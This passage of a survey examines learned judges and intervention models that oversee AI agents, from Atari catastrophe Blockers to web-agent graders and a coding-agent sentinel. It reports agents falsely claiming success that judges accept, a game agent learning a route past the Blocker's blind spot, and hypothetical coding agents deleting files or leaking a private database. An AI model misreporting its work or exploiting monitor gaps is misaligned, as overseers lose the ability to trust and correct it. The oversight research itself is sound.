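DeepMind trained an evaluator to predict whether an episode was labeled a success or a failure, given the instruction and a sample of video frames. The training data came only from recordings of people following instructions. Because people succeeded in 93% of these recordings, the researchers tracked balanced accuracy and trained on equal numbers of successes and failures. They also made artificial failures by pairing successful videos with instructions from other episodes. For example, a video of someone lifting a duck becomes a failure when paired with the instruction to put a robot on the bed. This provides more failures without new recordings, but real failures are often less obvious.

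The evaluator's balanced accuracy was 82% on recordings of people but only 62% on recordings of the best agent. Guessing would give 50%, and additional human raters averaged 90% across people and agents. The evaluator's accuracy dropped partly because people's episodes ended soon after they succeeded, whereas the agents' episodes ran for a fixed time. The evaluator was trained mostly on videos in which success came near the end, and it had to recognise success much earlier in the agents' videos.

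Yet across many versions of the agent, its predicted success rates closely followed the human ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.923 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). This is possible because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 57 of 100 episodes, and the evaluator wrongly fails 18 of these and wrongly passes 18 of the other 43. It reports the correct total of 57 successes, even though it misjudged 36 episodes and its balanced accuracy is about 63%.

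Such an evaluator can help researchers choose between versions of an agent without paying for new human ratings. It's much less suitable for rewarding individual episodes, because reinforcement learning would reinforce the 18 failures that it passed. DeepMind hoped to use evaluators to select settings and to train agents directly, but left both for future work. The evidence was also better for following instructions than for answering questions, where an early evaluator was significantly less accurate and overestimated success, probably because its training data contained few wrong answers.

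DeepMind's next method for comparing these agents, described in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), again relied on people. An agent takes over partway through a recorded scenario, and human annotators mark what it does as a success or a failure. Every agent faces the same scenarios, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on whatever people happened to ask each agent.

### Marking progress during an episode

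A single rating for a five-minute episode gives little information about which of an agent's actions were mistakes. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind had raters mark when an agent made progress towards its goal or moved away from it. If the goal was to put a tissue roll in the bath, raters marked picking up the roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

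The researchers treated each mark as a preference between two moments of the same episode. A positive mark between times $t$ and $t'$ means that the rater prefers the later situation. The model learns a value $U$ for everything that has happened so far, with

$$\Pr(\text{rater prefers } t' \text{ to } t) = \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big).$$

During reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the change in $U$. Over an episode, these rewards sum to the final value of $U$ minus its initial value. An agent that repeatedly drops and picks up the tissue roll therefore earns no net reward from doing so, if $U$ returns to the same value each time.

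DeepMind also tried copying the raters directly, with a model that predicted at each step whether a rater would make a positive mark, a negative one or none. This worked less well in preliminary experiments. A likely reason is that the exact moment of a click is partly arbitrary, since one rater may click when the agent touches the roll and another when the agent lifts it. Comparing the situations before and after the click removes much of this noise.

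In live interactions, the agents trained with these rewards succeeded about 92% as often as people did, and they did better than agents trained by imitation alone. Live human judgements are good evidence that the reward captured something useful. But most episodes had only one rater, so that rater's mistakes usually went uncorrected. Marks for progress can also favour familiar ways of doing a task over less obvious ones that work just as well.

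### Judging web agents

AgentRewardBench compares model graders' verdicts with human verdicts on agents that use websites. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating company records. Six researchers who worked on web agents judged whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They could open the website itself when screenshots weren't enough. The dataset includes their judgments but not a record of what they opened or looked at.

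A second expert labelled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the original success labels 89.3% of the time. The experts discussed disagreements until they settled on a clear label, which probably removed some mistakes.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges based on language models and focused on precision, the share of runs marked as successful that had succeeded. The highest precision was 69.8%, from a judge based on GPT-4o that recognised 83.1% of the successful runs. If a developer used it to select examples for training another agent, about three in ten of those examples would be failures.

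Precision would be lower still on harder tasks. In the part of this dataset that Gan and colleagues used for testing, 26% of the runs succeeded. At that rate, the GPT-4o judge's figures imply that it passes about 13% of failed runs. If only 10% of runs succeeded and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.83}{0.10 \times 0.83 + 0.90 \times 0.13} \approx 42\%.$$

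Most of the runs the grader approved would then be failures. A developer who measures precision on easy tasks should therefore not expect the same precision on difficult ones.

Unlike in the playroom, the judge's mistakes also didn't cancel out. The table gives success rates on WebArena, a collection of realistic websites, according to the experts, the judge, and the benchmark's usual fixed rules.

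| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated Qwen by 19 percentage points and GPT-4o by 8, so it wrongly ranked Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. The fixed rules made the same ranking error, but because they reject many correct answers over unimportant differences. For example, one rule accepts only "Acadia National Park" as the answer to a question about the national park nearest to the largest city in Maine, and rejects a full sentence that contains the same answer.

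Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's claims. In one task, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another experiment, Lù and colleagues withheld the final web page from a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini. Its precision was 60.7%, compared with 64.5% when it was given a screenshot of the page. It therefore seems to have based its verdicts mostly on the agent's actions and reasoning. Developers who trained an agent against such a judge could teach the agent to report success more convincingly.

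The results for side effects were much worse. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for a potentially harmful unnecessary action, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. A judge may therefore be almost useless for finding runs with side effects such as unwanted purchases, even if it is useful for counting completed tasks.

### Judges that inspect the workspace

Sometimes the log doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs to reach a verdict, and training can't supply it. Gan and colleagues tested judges on attempts to repair code, where success depended on tests that didn't appear in the log. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Their small model scored 0.531 before training, 0.645 after learning to copy the labels and 0.530 after further reinforcement learning.

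A model that grades finished work can use tools to inspect the result. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which an agent works in an isolated computer environment that stays open after the agent finishes. A separate evaluator then reads the record of the agent's actions and inspects the files and programs the agent left behind. If the task was to export a PDF that highlights overdue invoices, the log may show that the agent clicked "Export", but the evaluator can find and open the PDF to check whether the right invoices are highlighted.

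The evaluator supplements task-specific checking programs, which may miss some requirements. NorthCUA's developers still rely on those programs where mistakes would do the most harm. The first stage of training uses a broad set of runs judged successful. A later stage uses only long runs that passed a program's checks, and programs also provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. This division seems sensible, because an agent trained by reinforcement learning will keep repeating whatever passes the check.

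Inspecting the final state takes more time and computing power than reading a log, since each environment has to stay open until the evaluator has finished. The evaluator also needs the record of actions, because the final state can leave out evidence of what the agent did. For example, an agent may produce the right report but send a private document to the wrong person along the way, which the report file would not show.

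To train this sort of judge on human demonstrations, developers would need records of experts choosing which files to open, what to test and when to stop. If they instead let the judge explore and reward it for matching verdicts like those in AgentRewardBench, it might learn good checks by itself, but it might also learn to skip them whenever it could guess the verdict from the agent's log.

### A small trained judge or a prompted frontier model

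Gan and colleagues compared their four-billion-parameter judge with much larger models on two kinds of agent run. The web runs come from AgentRewardBench and have expert labels. In the other runs, an agent uses software tools during customer-service conversations, and a program labelled each run by checking the final state of a database. The figures below are AUROC scores.

| Judge | Web runs, human labels | Tool-use runs, program labels |
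|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.897 | 0.798 |
| Small model after training | 0.922 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 0.905 | 0.847 |

These results favour the trained judge on tool use and show little difference between it and GPT-5.6 Sol on the web. They provide only limited evidence about the value of human labels, because the small model's large improvement from training was on tool use, where a program supplied the labels. Training raised its score by just 0.025 on the web runs, which people had labelled. The web test had only 200 runs, and Gan and colleagues trained each judge once, so repeating the experiment could give a somewhat different result.

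The tool-use comparison is also uneven. Claude Sonnet 5's score leaves out the many runs for which it gave no usable probability. Those runs may have been easier or harder than the rest. The small judge's instructions also include the warning "The agent's own claims of success are not evidence", which addresses the weakness that Lù and colleagues found in earlier judges.

Gan and colleagues estimate that their strongest prompted model costs about 100 times as much per decision as the small judge, which can grade about ten runs a second on one graphics processor. Training takes a few hours of computing at most, so the main expense is the labels. The web judge used 914 labelled runs. An expert would need about 91 hours to label them at six minutes each, the review time that Gan and colleagues assume elsewhere.

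If labelling and training cost $L$, and the small judge costs $c$ per run, it becomes cheaper than the prompted model after

$$n = \frac{L}{100c - c} = \frac{L}{99c}$$

runs. Suppose the expert costs $50 an hour, so that the labels cost about $4,600, and the small judge costs one cent per run. It pays for itself after roughly 4,600 runs. A company that checks thousands of similar runs a week would recover the cost quickly, but a researcher with 500 runs would do better to prompt a larger model or label them all by hand.

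The savings shrink if each new task needs new labels, and the evidence on transfer between tasks isn't encouraging. When Gan and colleagues trained the small model without any web data, it scored 0.902 on the web runs, barely above its score before training. When they left out the tool-use data, it scored 0.794 on tool use, slightly below its untrained score. Prompted models don't need labels for training, but they don't transfer reliably either. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on the web runs but no better than the untrained small model on tool use. A developer who moves either kind of judge to a new task therefore needs some human verdicts from that task, at least to check the judge.

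Those checks should include several attempts at the same task. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, depending on how hard it is, so a judge could get a good AUROC by scoring easy tasks higher than hard ones, even if its scores don't reflect whether a particular agent did the work. Comparing its scores for a successful and a failed attempt at the same task would show whether it can tell them apart.

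## Models that stop or correct an agent during a task

An intervention model's decision changes what the agent does next, unlike a judge's verdict on finished work. If the agent is still learning, the decision may also change what it learns.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues wanted a game-playing program to learn by trial and error without taking a single catastrophic action, even at the start. Penalties can't achieve this, because the program has to try an action before it can learn that the action is penalised. They therefore put a person between the program and the game:

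1. The program proposes an action. The game runs slowly enough for the person to check every frame.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it. The game receives a safe action instead, and the program receives a penalty.
3. The software stores the frame, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. After about 4.5 hours, the person stops. A small image classifier, called the Blocker, learns to predict the person's decisions.
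5. The Blocker takes over, and the game runs at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Two of the researchers watched the agent play. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

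A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseer only had to recognise immediate danger and didn't need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The researchers wanted almost no misses and would accept false alarms, so they started with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raised it until the program could learn the game. This works when false alarms do little harm, as in these games, where the program only has to make a different move.

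In Pong and Space Invaders, the programs learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while programs with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on programs it hadn't seen in training, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the Blocker could be removed once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, by training some programs with penalties alone after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, these programs never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could gain by breaking the rule.

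In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophes because of forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops seeing examples of it, and further learning can overwrite what it learned from them. While it was still learning, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers both froze its learning and made it always choose its preferred action. Making it choose that action without freezing its learning didn't help. A long record of good behaviour is therefore a weak reason to remove the overseer from an agent that is still learning.

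### A death the Blocker didn't recognise

Road Runner was harder because a program that dies at the right time repeats part of the first level, where it can score more points than on the unfamiliar second level. Programs trained by reinforcement learning often learn to do this, so the Blocker had to stop behavior that the training rewarded.

With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames, then rose almost to the rate without oversight. Videos showed that the program had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because the corner looks different from the rest of the screen.

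The program didn't need to know that a Blocker existed. It tried many ways of dying, and training reinforced the one that got through.

Saunders and colleagues then looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and trained the Blocker again.

| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Average frames between deaths |
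|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker trained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Twenty minutes of relabelling cut failures by a factor of 20, and few safety measures achieve as much with so little work. The researchers looked for errors partly by checking frames where the classifier disagreed with the recorded label, a method other projects could easily copy.

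But the goal was zero deaths, and at the improved rate there would be about 1,600 deaths in another 16 million frames. The corrected Blocker may also have had blind spots that the program didn't find. Saunders and colleagues suggested more rounds of human oversight as the program reaches new situations, which is close to what DAgger does.

### What the human time costs

The human's 4.5 hours were enough partly because the untrained program kept making the same mistake. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

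$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person takes to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

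Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with a program that was already this careful, the calculation would have been

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}.$$

That is 110 days of continuous work, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks, to train a classifier to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen. The safer an agent already is, the longer it takes to collect examples of what its overseer should stop.

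The formula treats all catastrophes as one kind. If there are several kinds and the Blocker needs examples of each, the rarest kind can determine how long the person has to watch. Suppose a second kind occurs once in 10,000 observations and also requires 120 examples. The person would have to watch for about 267 hours to collect them, compared with 4.4 hours for the 120 examples of the common kind.

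Faster labelling can't solve this. Saunders and colleagues think a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and labelling at that speed would still take about 14 days instead of 110. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would reduce $N$. This is one reason to expect better results from current language models, which already contain a good deal of information about which actions are dangerous.

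Reducing $\rho$ would probably save the most human time. An agent could seek out catastrophes in a simulation, so that the person sees many in a short time. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger. But breaks would require a rule for when the person can look away, and that rule mustn't miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it would need much of the reliability that the Blocker lacked.

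The breaks would matter most in large environments. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a program might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. A person who spent 0.8 seconds on each frame would need about two and a half years to watch them all.

### Taking over from robots and cars

In robotics and driving, the overseer usually takes the controls for a while, so the record also shows how to recover from trouble. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods by whether the person or a learned rule decides when to hand over control.

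In HG-DAgger, a human driver watches the car and takes over when they judge that it is in an unsafe state. The driver's actions then become new training data for the car. Unlike in ordinary DAgger, the driver doesn't have to label everything that happens. HG-DAgger also measures how uncertain the driving model was in the states where the driver took over, and uses this to set a threshold that lets the trained model flag similar states by itself.

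The driver still has to watch all the time. ThriftyDAgger is meant to avoid this by having the robot ask for help. According to Wan and colleagues, the robot asks when the situation is unfamiliar or seems likely to end in failure, and it can make only a limited number of requests.

Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger, though. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give two examples from a driving simulator. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right and the human thought a takeover was necessary, but a common measure of the driving model's uncertainty didn't trigger a request for help. In the other, the same measure triggered a request while a more skilled model was handling a curve safely.

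Their method, AIM, learns a score from takeovers instead. A person first supervises a few drives in the usual way. For each state $s$ in which the person took control, AIM compares the person's action $a_h$ with the action $a_r$ that the current driving model would take. It trains the score $Q$ towards these targets:

$$Q(s, a_h) \to -1, \qquad Q(s, a_r) \to +1 \ \text{ if } \|a_r - a_h\|^2 > \epsilon.$$

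The model hands control to the person when the score of its intended action exceeds a threshold. The person then drives until the model's intended action is again within $\epsilon$ of their own. As the model improves, its actions differ less from the person's, so its scores fall and it hands over control less often. Another part of the training spreads high scores to earlier states, so the model can hand over control before it makes the mistake.

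Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency, based on tests in simulated driving and simple grid worlds.

AIM assumes that a person would take over whenever the model's action differs enough from their own. This can produce unnecessary requests for help. For example, if a driver would pass a parked van slowly and the model would stop and wait, the actions differ a lot, but neither is dangerous.

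### Learning from the decision not to step in

If a supervisor watches a robot for ten minutes and takes over for 20 seconds, most training methods learn mainly from those 20 seconds. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that the remaining time is useful too, because the supervisor could have stepped in and chose not to.

Their example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter. The owner will probably take over, because they expect the robot to break it. If the jar is plastic, they may let the robot carry on. The decision depends on what the owner expects the robot to do, how bad that would be, and how much trouble it is to take over:

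$$\Pr(\text{take over}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big).$$

Here $Q$ measures how good an action is, $a$ is what the person would do, $\hat\pi$ is the person's prediction of what the robot will do, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability, so a result of zero means a 50% probability.

Suppose the person's action is 3 points better than the robot's expected action when the jar is glass and 0.5 points better when it's plastic. With $c = 1$, the person takes over 98% of the time for glass and 31% for plastic. If the controls are across the room, so that $c = 3$, the figure for glass drops to 50%, and the other half of the time the record contains no objection even though the robot is behaving just as badly.

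MILE learns the person's policy and their expectations of the robot together, from the takeovers and the periods when the person doesn't intervene. After 15 episodes in each of four simulated tasks, it matched or beat every method Korkmaz and Bıyık compared it with. However, the people in these tests were also simulated, and used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over. That gives MILE an advantage it might not have with real people, who get tired, look away or trust the robot too much.

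### People step in when progress stalls

MILE and AIM both connect a takeover to what the robot is doing or is about to do, but real supervisors may be responding to something that changes more slowly. For the preprint *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs contained about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

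To measure how well the robot was doing, they trained another robot until it could do each task reliably. This gave them an estimate $V(s)$ of how promising any situation was. The robot's immediate actions turned out to be about equally good whether or not people stepped in. What differed was recent progress,

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}),$$

where $k$ is a number of steps. People tended to take over after this had levelled off or fallen. The researchers turned this into a rule that predicts a likely takeover when progress is below a threshold, and compared it with two alternatives on held-out human data.

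| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Stalled progress was the best predictor, but more than four out of five of its predictions were wrong, and it missed nearly 40% of the takeovers. It also requires a reliable estimate of progress, which the researchers got from a robot that had already mastered the task. A developer supervising an agent on a new kind of task wouldn't have an agent that had already mastered it.

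Lack of progress may have predicted interventions partly because participants were instructed to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

A bigger problem for a safety overseer is that a model trained on takeovers like those in the study could become good at rescuing stuck agents without learning to stop destructive ones. A robot arm on a table commonly fails by getting stuck, which does little harm. But a coding agent that deletes a customer's files to free up disk space may be making excellent progress on its task.

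The corrections were often poor. After a human correction, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best available action. The figure for prepared demonstrations was 1.91. Around 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The controls may partly explain this, since participants moved the arm with a kind of joystick that couldn't rotate it. A model trained to copy the corrections exactly would also copy these mistakes.

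Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a bonus for the steps a person took, and let reinforcement learning find better steps close to those. Reinforcement learning normally passes some of the credit for a reward back to earlier steps, so the robot could learn to get stuck in order to receive help and the bonus that comes with it. The researchers prevent this by keeping two estimates of value and excluding the bonus from the one used to pass credit back.

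On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL learned to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, succeeding in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined copying with ordinary reinforcement learning never completed the task, although people took control 36 times during its training and 17 times during Q-OIL's. In a second task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded seven times and the other method three times, in only ten attempts each. The results suggest that human corrections can help train an agent even when they're too clumsy to copy.

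### Predicting when people will interrupt a web agent

CowCorpus, Guo and colleagues' collection of web-agent runs, records the same kind of decision on ordinary websites. Its 400 runs contain 2,748 actions by a GPT-4o agent and 1,476 by the 20 human participants.

Besides correcting errors and expressing preferences, participants stepped in to handle things the agent couldn't, such as drop-down menus and captchas. Some also took over early to prevent an irreversible mistake, especially when repeating a task that had gone wrong. Participants could try each task up to three times but kept only one attempt. The log may therefore show a takeover without the earlier failure that prompted it, and a model trained on the log can't learn the connection between the two.

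Guo and colleagues use a timing score to measure whether a model predicts an intervention at the right step. For each real intervention, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(1)}\,\sigma\Big(I - 0.2\sum_i d_i^2\Big),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. Each $d_i$ is the distance in steps from an earlier false alarm to the real intervention, and $\sigma$ is the function used earlier to turn preference scores into probabilities. A perfect prediction with no false alarms scores 1. One false alarm a step earlier lowers the score to 0.94, one three steps earlier lowers it to 0.42, and one five steps earlier lowers it to 0.02.

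This scoring makes sense for an assistant that shouldn't pester its user, but much less sense for safety. A warning five steps before an irreversible purchase could be very useful, but the score penalizes it heavily.

The formula also seems incomplete. A model that never interrupts should score $\sigma(0)/\sigma(1) \approx 0.68$ by this formula, but Guo and colleagues report a score of 0. They must have applied a further rule for missed interventions.

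The table shows each prompted model in the setting that gave it the best timing score. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Timing score | Interventions caught, of 37 | False alarms, in 214 other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 0.303 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted | 0.293 | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with two examples | 0.287 | 19 | 86 |
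| GPT-4o, prompted with two examples | 0.206 | 10 | 58 |
| Always intervene | 0.151 | 37 | 214 |

The trained Gemma model leads by 0.01, but this lead means very little. The test set has only 37 intervention steps, so predicting one more of them perfectly could change a model's score by around 0.03. A smaller trained model, LLaVA 8B, scored 0.201, below all three prompted models. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are much stronger.

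The timing score also doesn't show how many interventions a model misses, and Gemma caught fewer than any of the prompted models in the table. A score near 1 isn't realistic for any model, because people given the same instructions disagree about when to interrupt.

Asking the prompted models to reason first made their timing worse in most comparisons. Claude 4 Sonnet's score, for example, fell from 0.293 to 0.164. Guo and colleagues suggest that people often interrupt on intuition, which explicit reasoning doesn't reproduce well. The test set is small, so the drop could also be partly due to chance.

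They then built the intervention predictor into a browser extension. The underlying agent stayed the same, but it asked for help only when the predictor forecast that the person would step in. Sixteen people used it, and their average ratings were 36.8% higher than those for the earlier version.

The comparison wasn't controlled. Only four of the original 20 participants came back, and the 12 new participants had never used the earlier version. Participants rated aspects such as control, effort and speed. Their ratings show that they liked having fewer interruptions, but not whether the predictor let more mistakes through.

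### A sentinel for coding agents

Zhao and colleagues built a small intervention model, or sentinel, that tries to improve a coding agent's chances of finishing its task. Before each action, the sentinel chooses one of three responses:

- **Allow:** the action goes ahead.
- **Redirect:** the sentinel withholds the action, explains the problem, and has the agent propose another.
- **Pause:** the agent stops and asks a person for information, permission or a preference that it can't work out itself.

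The training and test data, called SWE-Intervene, contain 6,923 decisions. About two thirds come from collections of runs by coding agents. The other 2,383 come from sessions in which real developers worked with a coding agent.

GPT-5.5, rather than the developers, labelled most of the data from those sessions, and it could see how each run continued. Under its guidelines, it had to consider whether a problem threatened the task, whether the agent was already fixing it, and what an intervention would achieve. The human auditors removed 570 of the 2,252 interventions it proposed, but didn't audit the actions it had labelled "allow" in the same way.

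Some of the pause examples came from agents' questions to developers. Zhao and colleagues removed the question and the answer from these examples, so the sentinel had to predict from the earlier steps that the agent should ask. People shaped the labels through the guidelines and the audit, but the sentinel mostly learns to imitate judgements a language model made with hindsight.

Hindsight also plays a part in the training. A larger "teacher" model sees the proposed action and what happened afterwards, and learns whether an intervention was warranted. The sentinel sees only what was known beforehand. Its loss for each decision is roughly

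$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, m\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{sentinel}),$$

where $x$ is what the sentinel sees, $y$ is the label and $\lambda$ controls the teacher's influence. KL measures how far the sentinel's probabilities are from the teacher's. The switch $m$ is 1 only if the teacher gives the right answer and seeing the future made it more confident in that answer.

If an agent edits a configuration file and the program stops working ten steps later, the teacher can connect the two events, and the sentinel learns which features of the earlier situation tend to precede such failures. When the later steps don't help judge the edit, the switch is 0 and the sentinel learns from the label alone.

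The better of two sentinels is small by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters. On the SWE-Intervene test set, its F1 score for interventions was 79%. F1 combines the share of needed interventions the sentinel catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The test labels came from the same process as the training labels, so the score mainly measures agreement with GPT-5.5 after the audit. On RootSE, a separate test of finding the earliest decisive error in failed coding runs, the sentinel picked the exact step 9.8% of the time and came within one step 15.7% of the time. These scores are low, though better than those of all five other methods Zhao and colleagues tried on a model of the same size.

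More useful evidence comes from running coding agents with and without the sentinel on two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 real software problems. The test also used 100 tasks from Ask or Assume, which leaves important details out of the task descriptions. When an agent asked a question about one of these tasks, a language model with the full description answered as the user.

| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified Mini, alone | With sentinel | Ask or Assume, alone | With sentinel |
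|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

The sentinel helped in every case, and it's encouraging that such a small model could improve much larger ones. But the number of tasks was small. Qwen3-Coder's gain from 30% to 44% means it solved 22 problems instead of 15. The sentinel turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure. If each of those nine changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

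In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues had the sentinel reuse earlier calculations to save time. This should have barely changed its decisions, and in a check of 896 identical inputs only 13 changed, but the number of solved problems fell from 22 to 18. If such a minor technical change can lead to four fewer solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain of three on the same test could easily be chance.

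The sentinel intervened 242 times in the Qwen3-Coder runs. Zhao and colleagues rated 45% of these interventions as beneficial, 44% as neutral and 11% as harmful. When they only prompted the small model to check each step, they got just one beneficial intervention in 24. This shows that the small model needed training, but they didn't test whether a trained small sentinel works better than a frontier model prompted to do the same job.

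Zhao and colleagues also compared the full sentinel with two versions trained without the teacher's hindsight. Those versions raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the necessary interventions, and Qwen3-Coder solved only 34% and 36% of the problems with them. The researchers explain that a coding agent can often recognise a needless warning and carry on, whereas a missed mistake goes ahead. The right threshold therefore depends partly on who handles the false alarms, because a person who receives 100 unnecessary warnings will probably start approving everything, while an agent won't get tired of reading them.

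This sentinel's guidelines call for an intervention only when an action threatens the task or the agent needs something from a person, so a developer shouldn't rely on it as a safety system. If an agent could fix a bug faster by uploading a private database to a public debugging site, the upload wouldn't threaten the task, and the second condition would apply only if GPT-5.5 noticed that the upload needed permission. Training a model to stop such actions would require labels for whether an action could cause harm, even when it helps the agent finish.

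## Testing whether a model can stand in for a human evaluator

To find out whether a model can replace a human evaluator, a developer has to compare it with several people on new work, and then check whether those people were right. A model that matches most of the labels in its dataset can still be a poor substitute for a person, because the labels may all come from one unusual annotator, or the test cases may be near copies of the training cases.

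### Setting up the comparison

A mistake in an early step can make all the later numbers meaningless, so the order matters.

1. **Hold out whole tasks.** If an agent made 40 attempts to export the same invoices, all 40 belong in the training data or all 40 in the test. Otherwise the model can do well by remembering what the right invoices look like.
2. **Fix the model's instructions and threshold** before anyone sees the test results.
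3. **Have at least three people label each test item** independently, without seeing the model's verdict. People who see a verdict tend to adopt it, which would make the model look better than it is.
4. **Measure how well the people agree with one another.** If they barely agree, the task needs rewriting, and no score for the model means much.
5. **Compare the model with each person, then with their consensus.**

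Comparing the model only with the consensus can make it look worse than it is. Suppose three people each give the correct yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is correct 97% of the time, but an equally accurate fourth person would match that vote only 88% of the time. A model that also scores 88% may look inadequate even though it matches the vote as often as another person would.

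Measuring agreement separately for each criterion is also useful. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three models' judgments with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The models' overall kappas were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but on single criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1. A developer could use a model for the criteria with high agreement and leave the others to people.

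### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 actions and judged 20 of them harmful. The table shows how three hypothetical models would score. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the harmful actions and its accuracy on the safe ones.

| Model | Harmful actions caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
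| Allows everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 50% |
| Flags few actions | 15 | 30 | 96.5% | 0.45 | 86% |
| Flags many actions | 20 | 100 | 90.0% | 0.26 | 95% |

The model that does nothing has the highest raw agreement, the second model has the highest kappa, and the third has the highest balanced accuracy. Kappa depends on how common harmful actions are. If 500 of the 1,000 actions were harmful and the third model made errors at the same rates, its kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.90.

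Researchers disagree about which measure to use. The psychosis study uses kappa because it copes with imbalanced labels, and kappa gives no credit to a model that allows everything. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against kappa because it can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even for a model that handles the rare cases well, and because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known. The second argument is a good one when the test uses planted bugs, but the right answers often aren't known when a model is compared with human evaluators. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Publishing the counts of misses and false alarms would be better still, since readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

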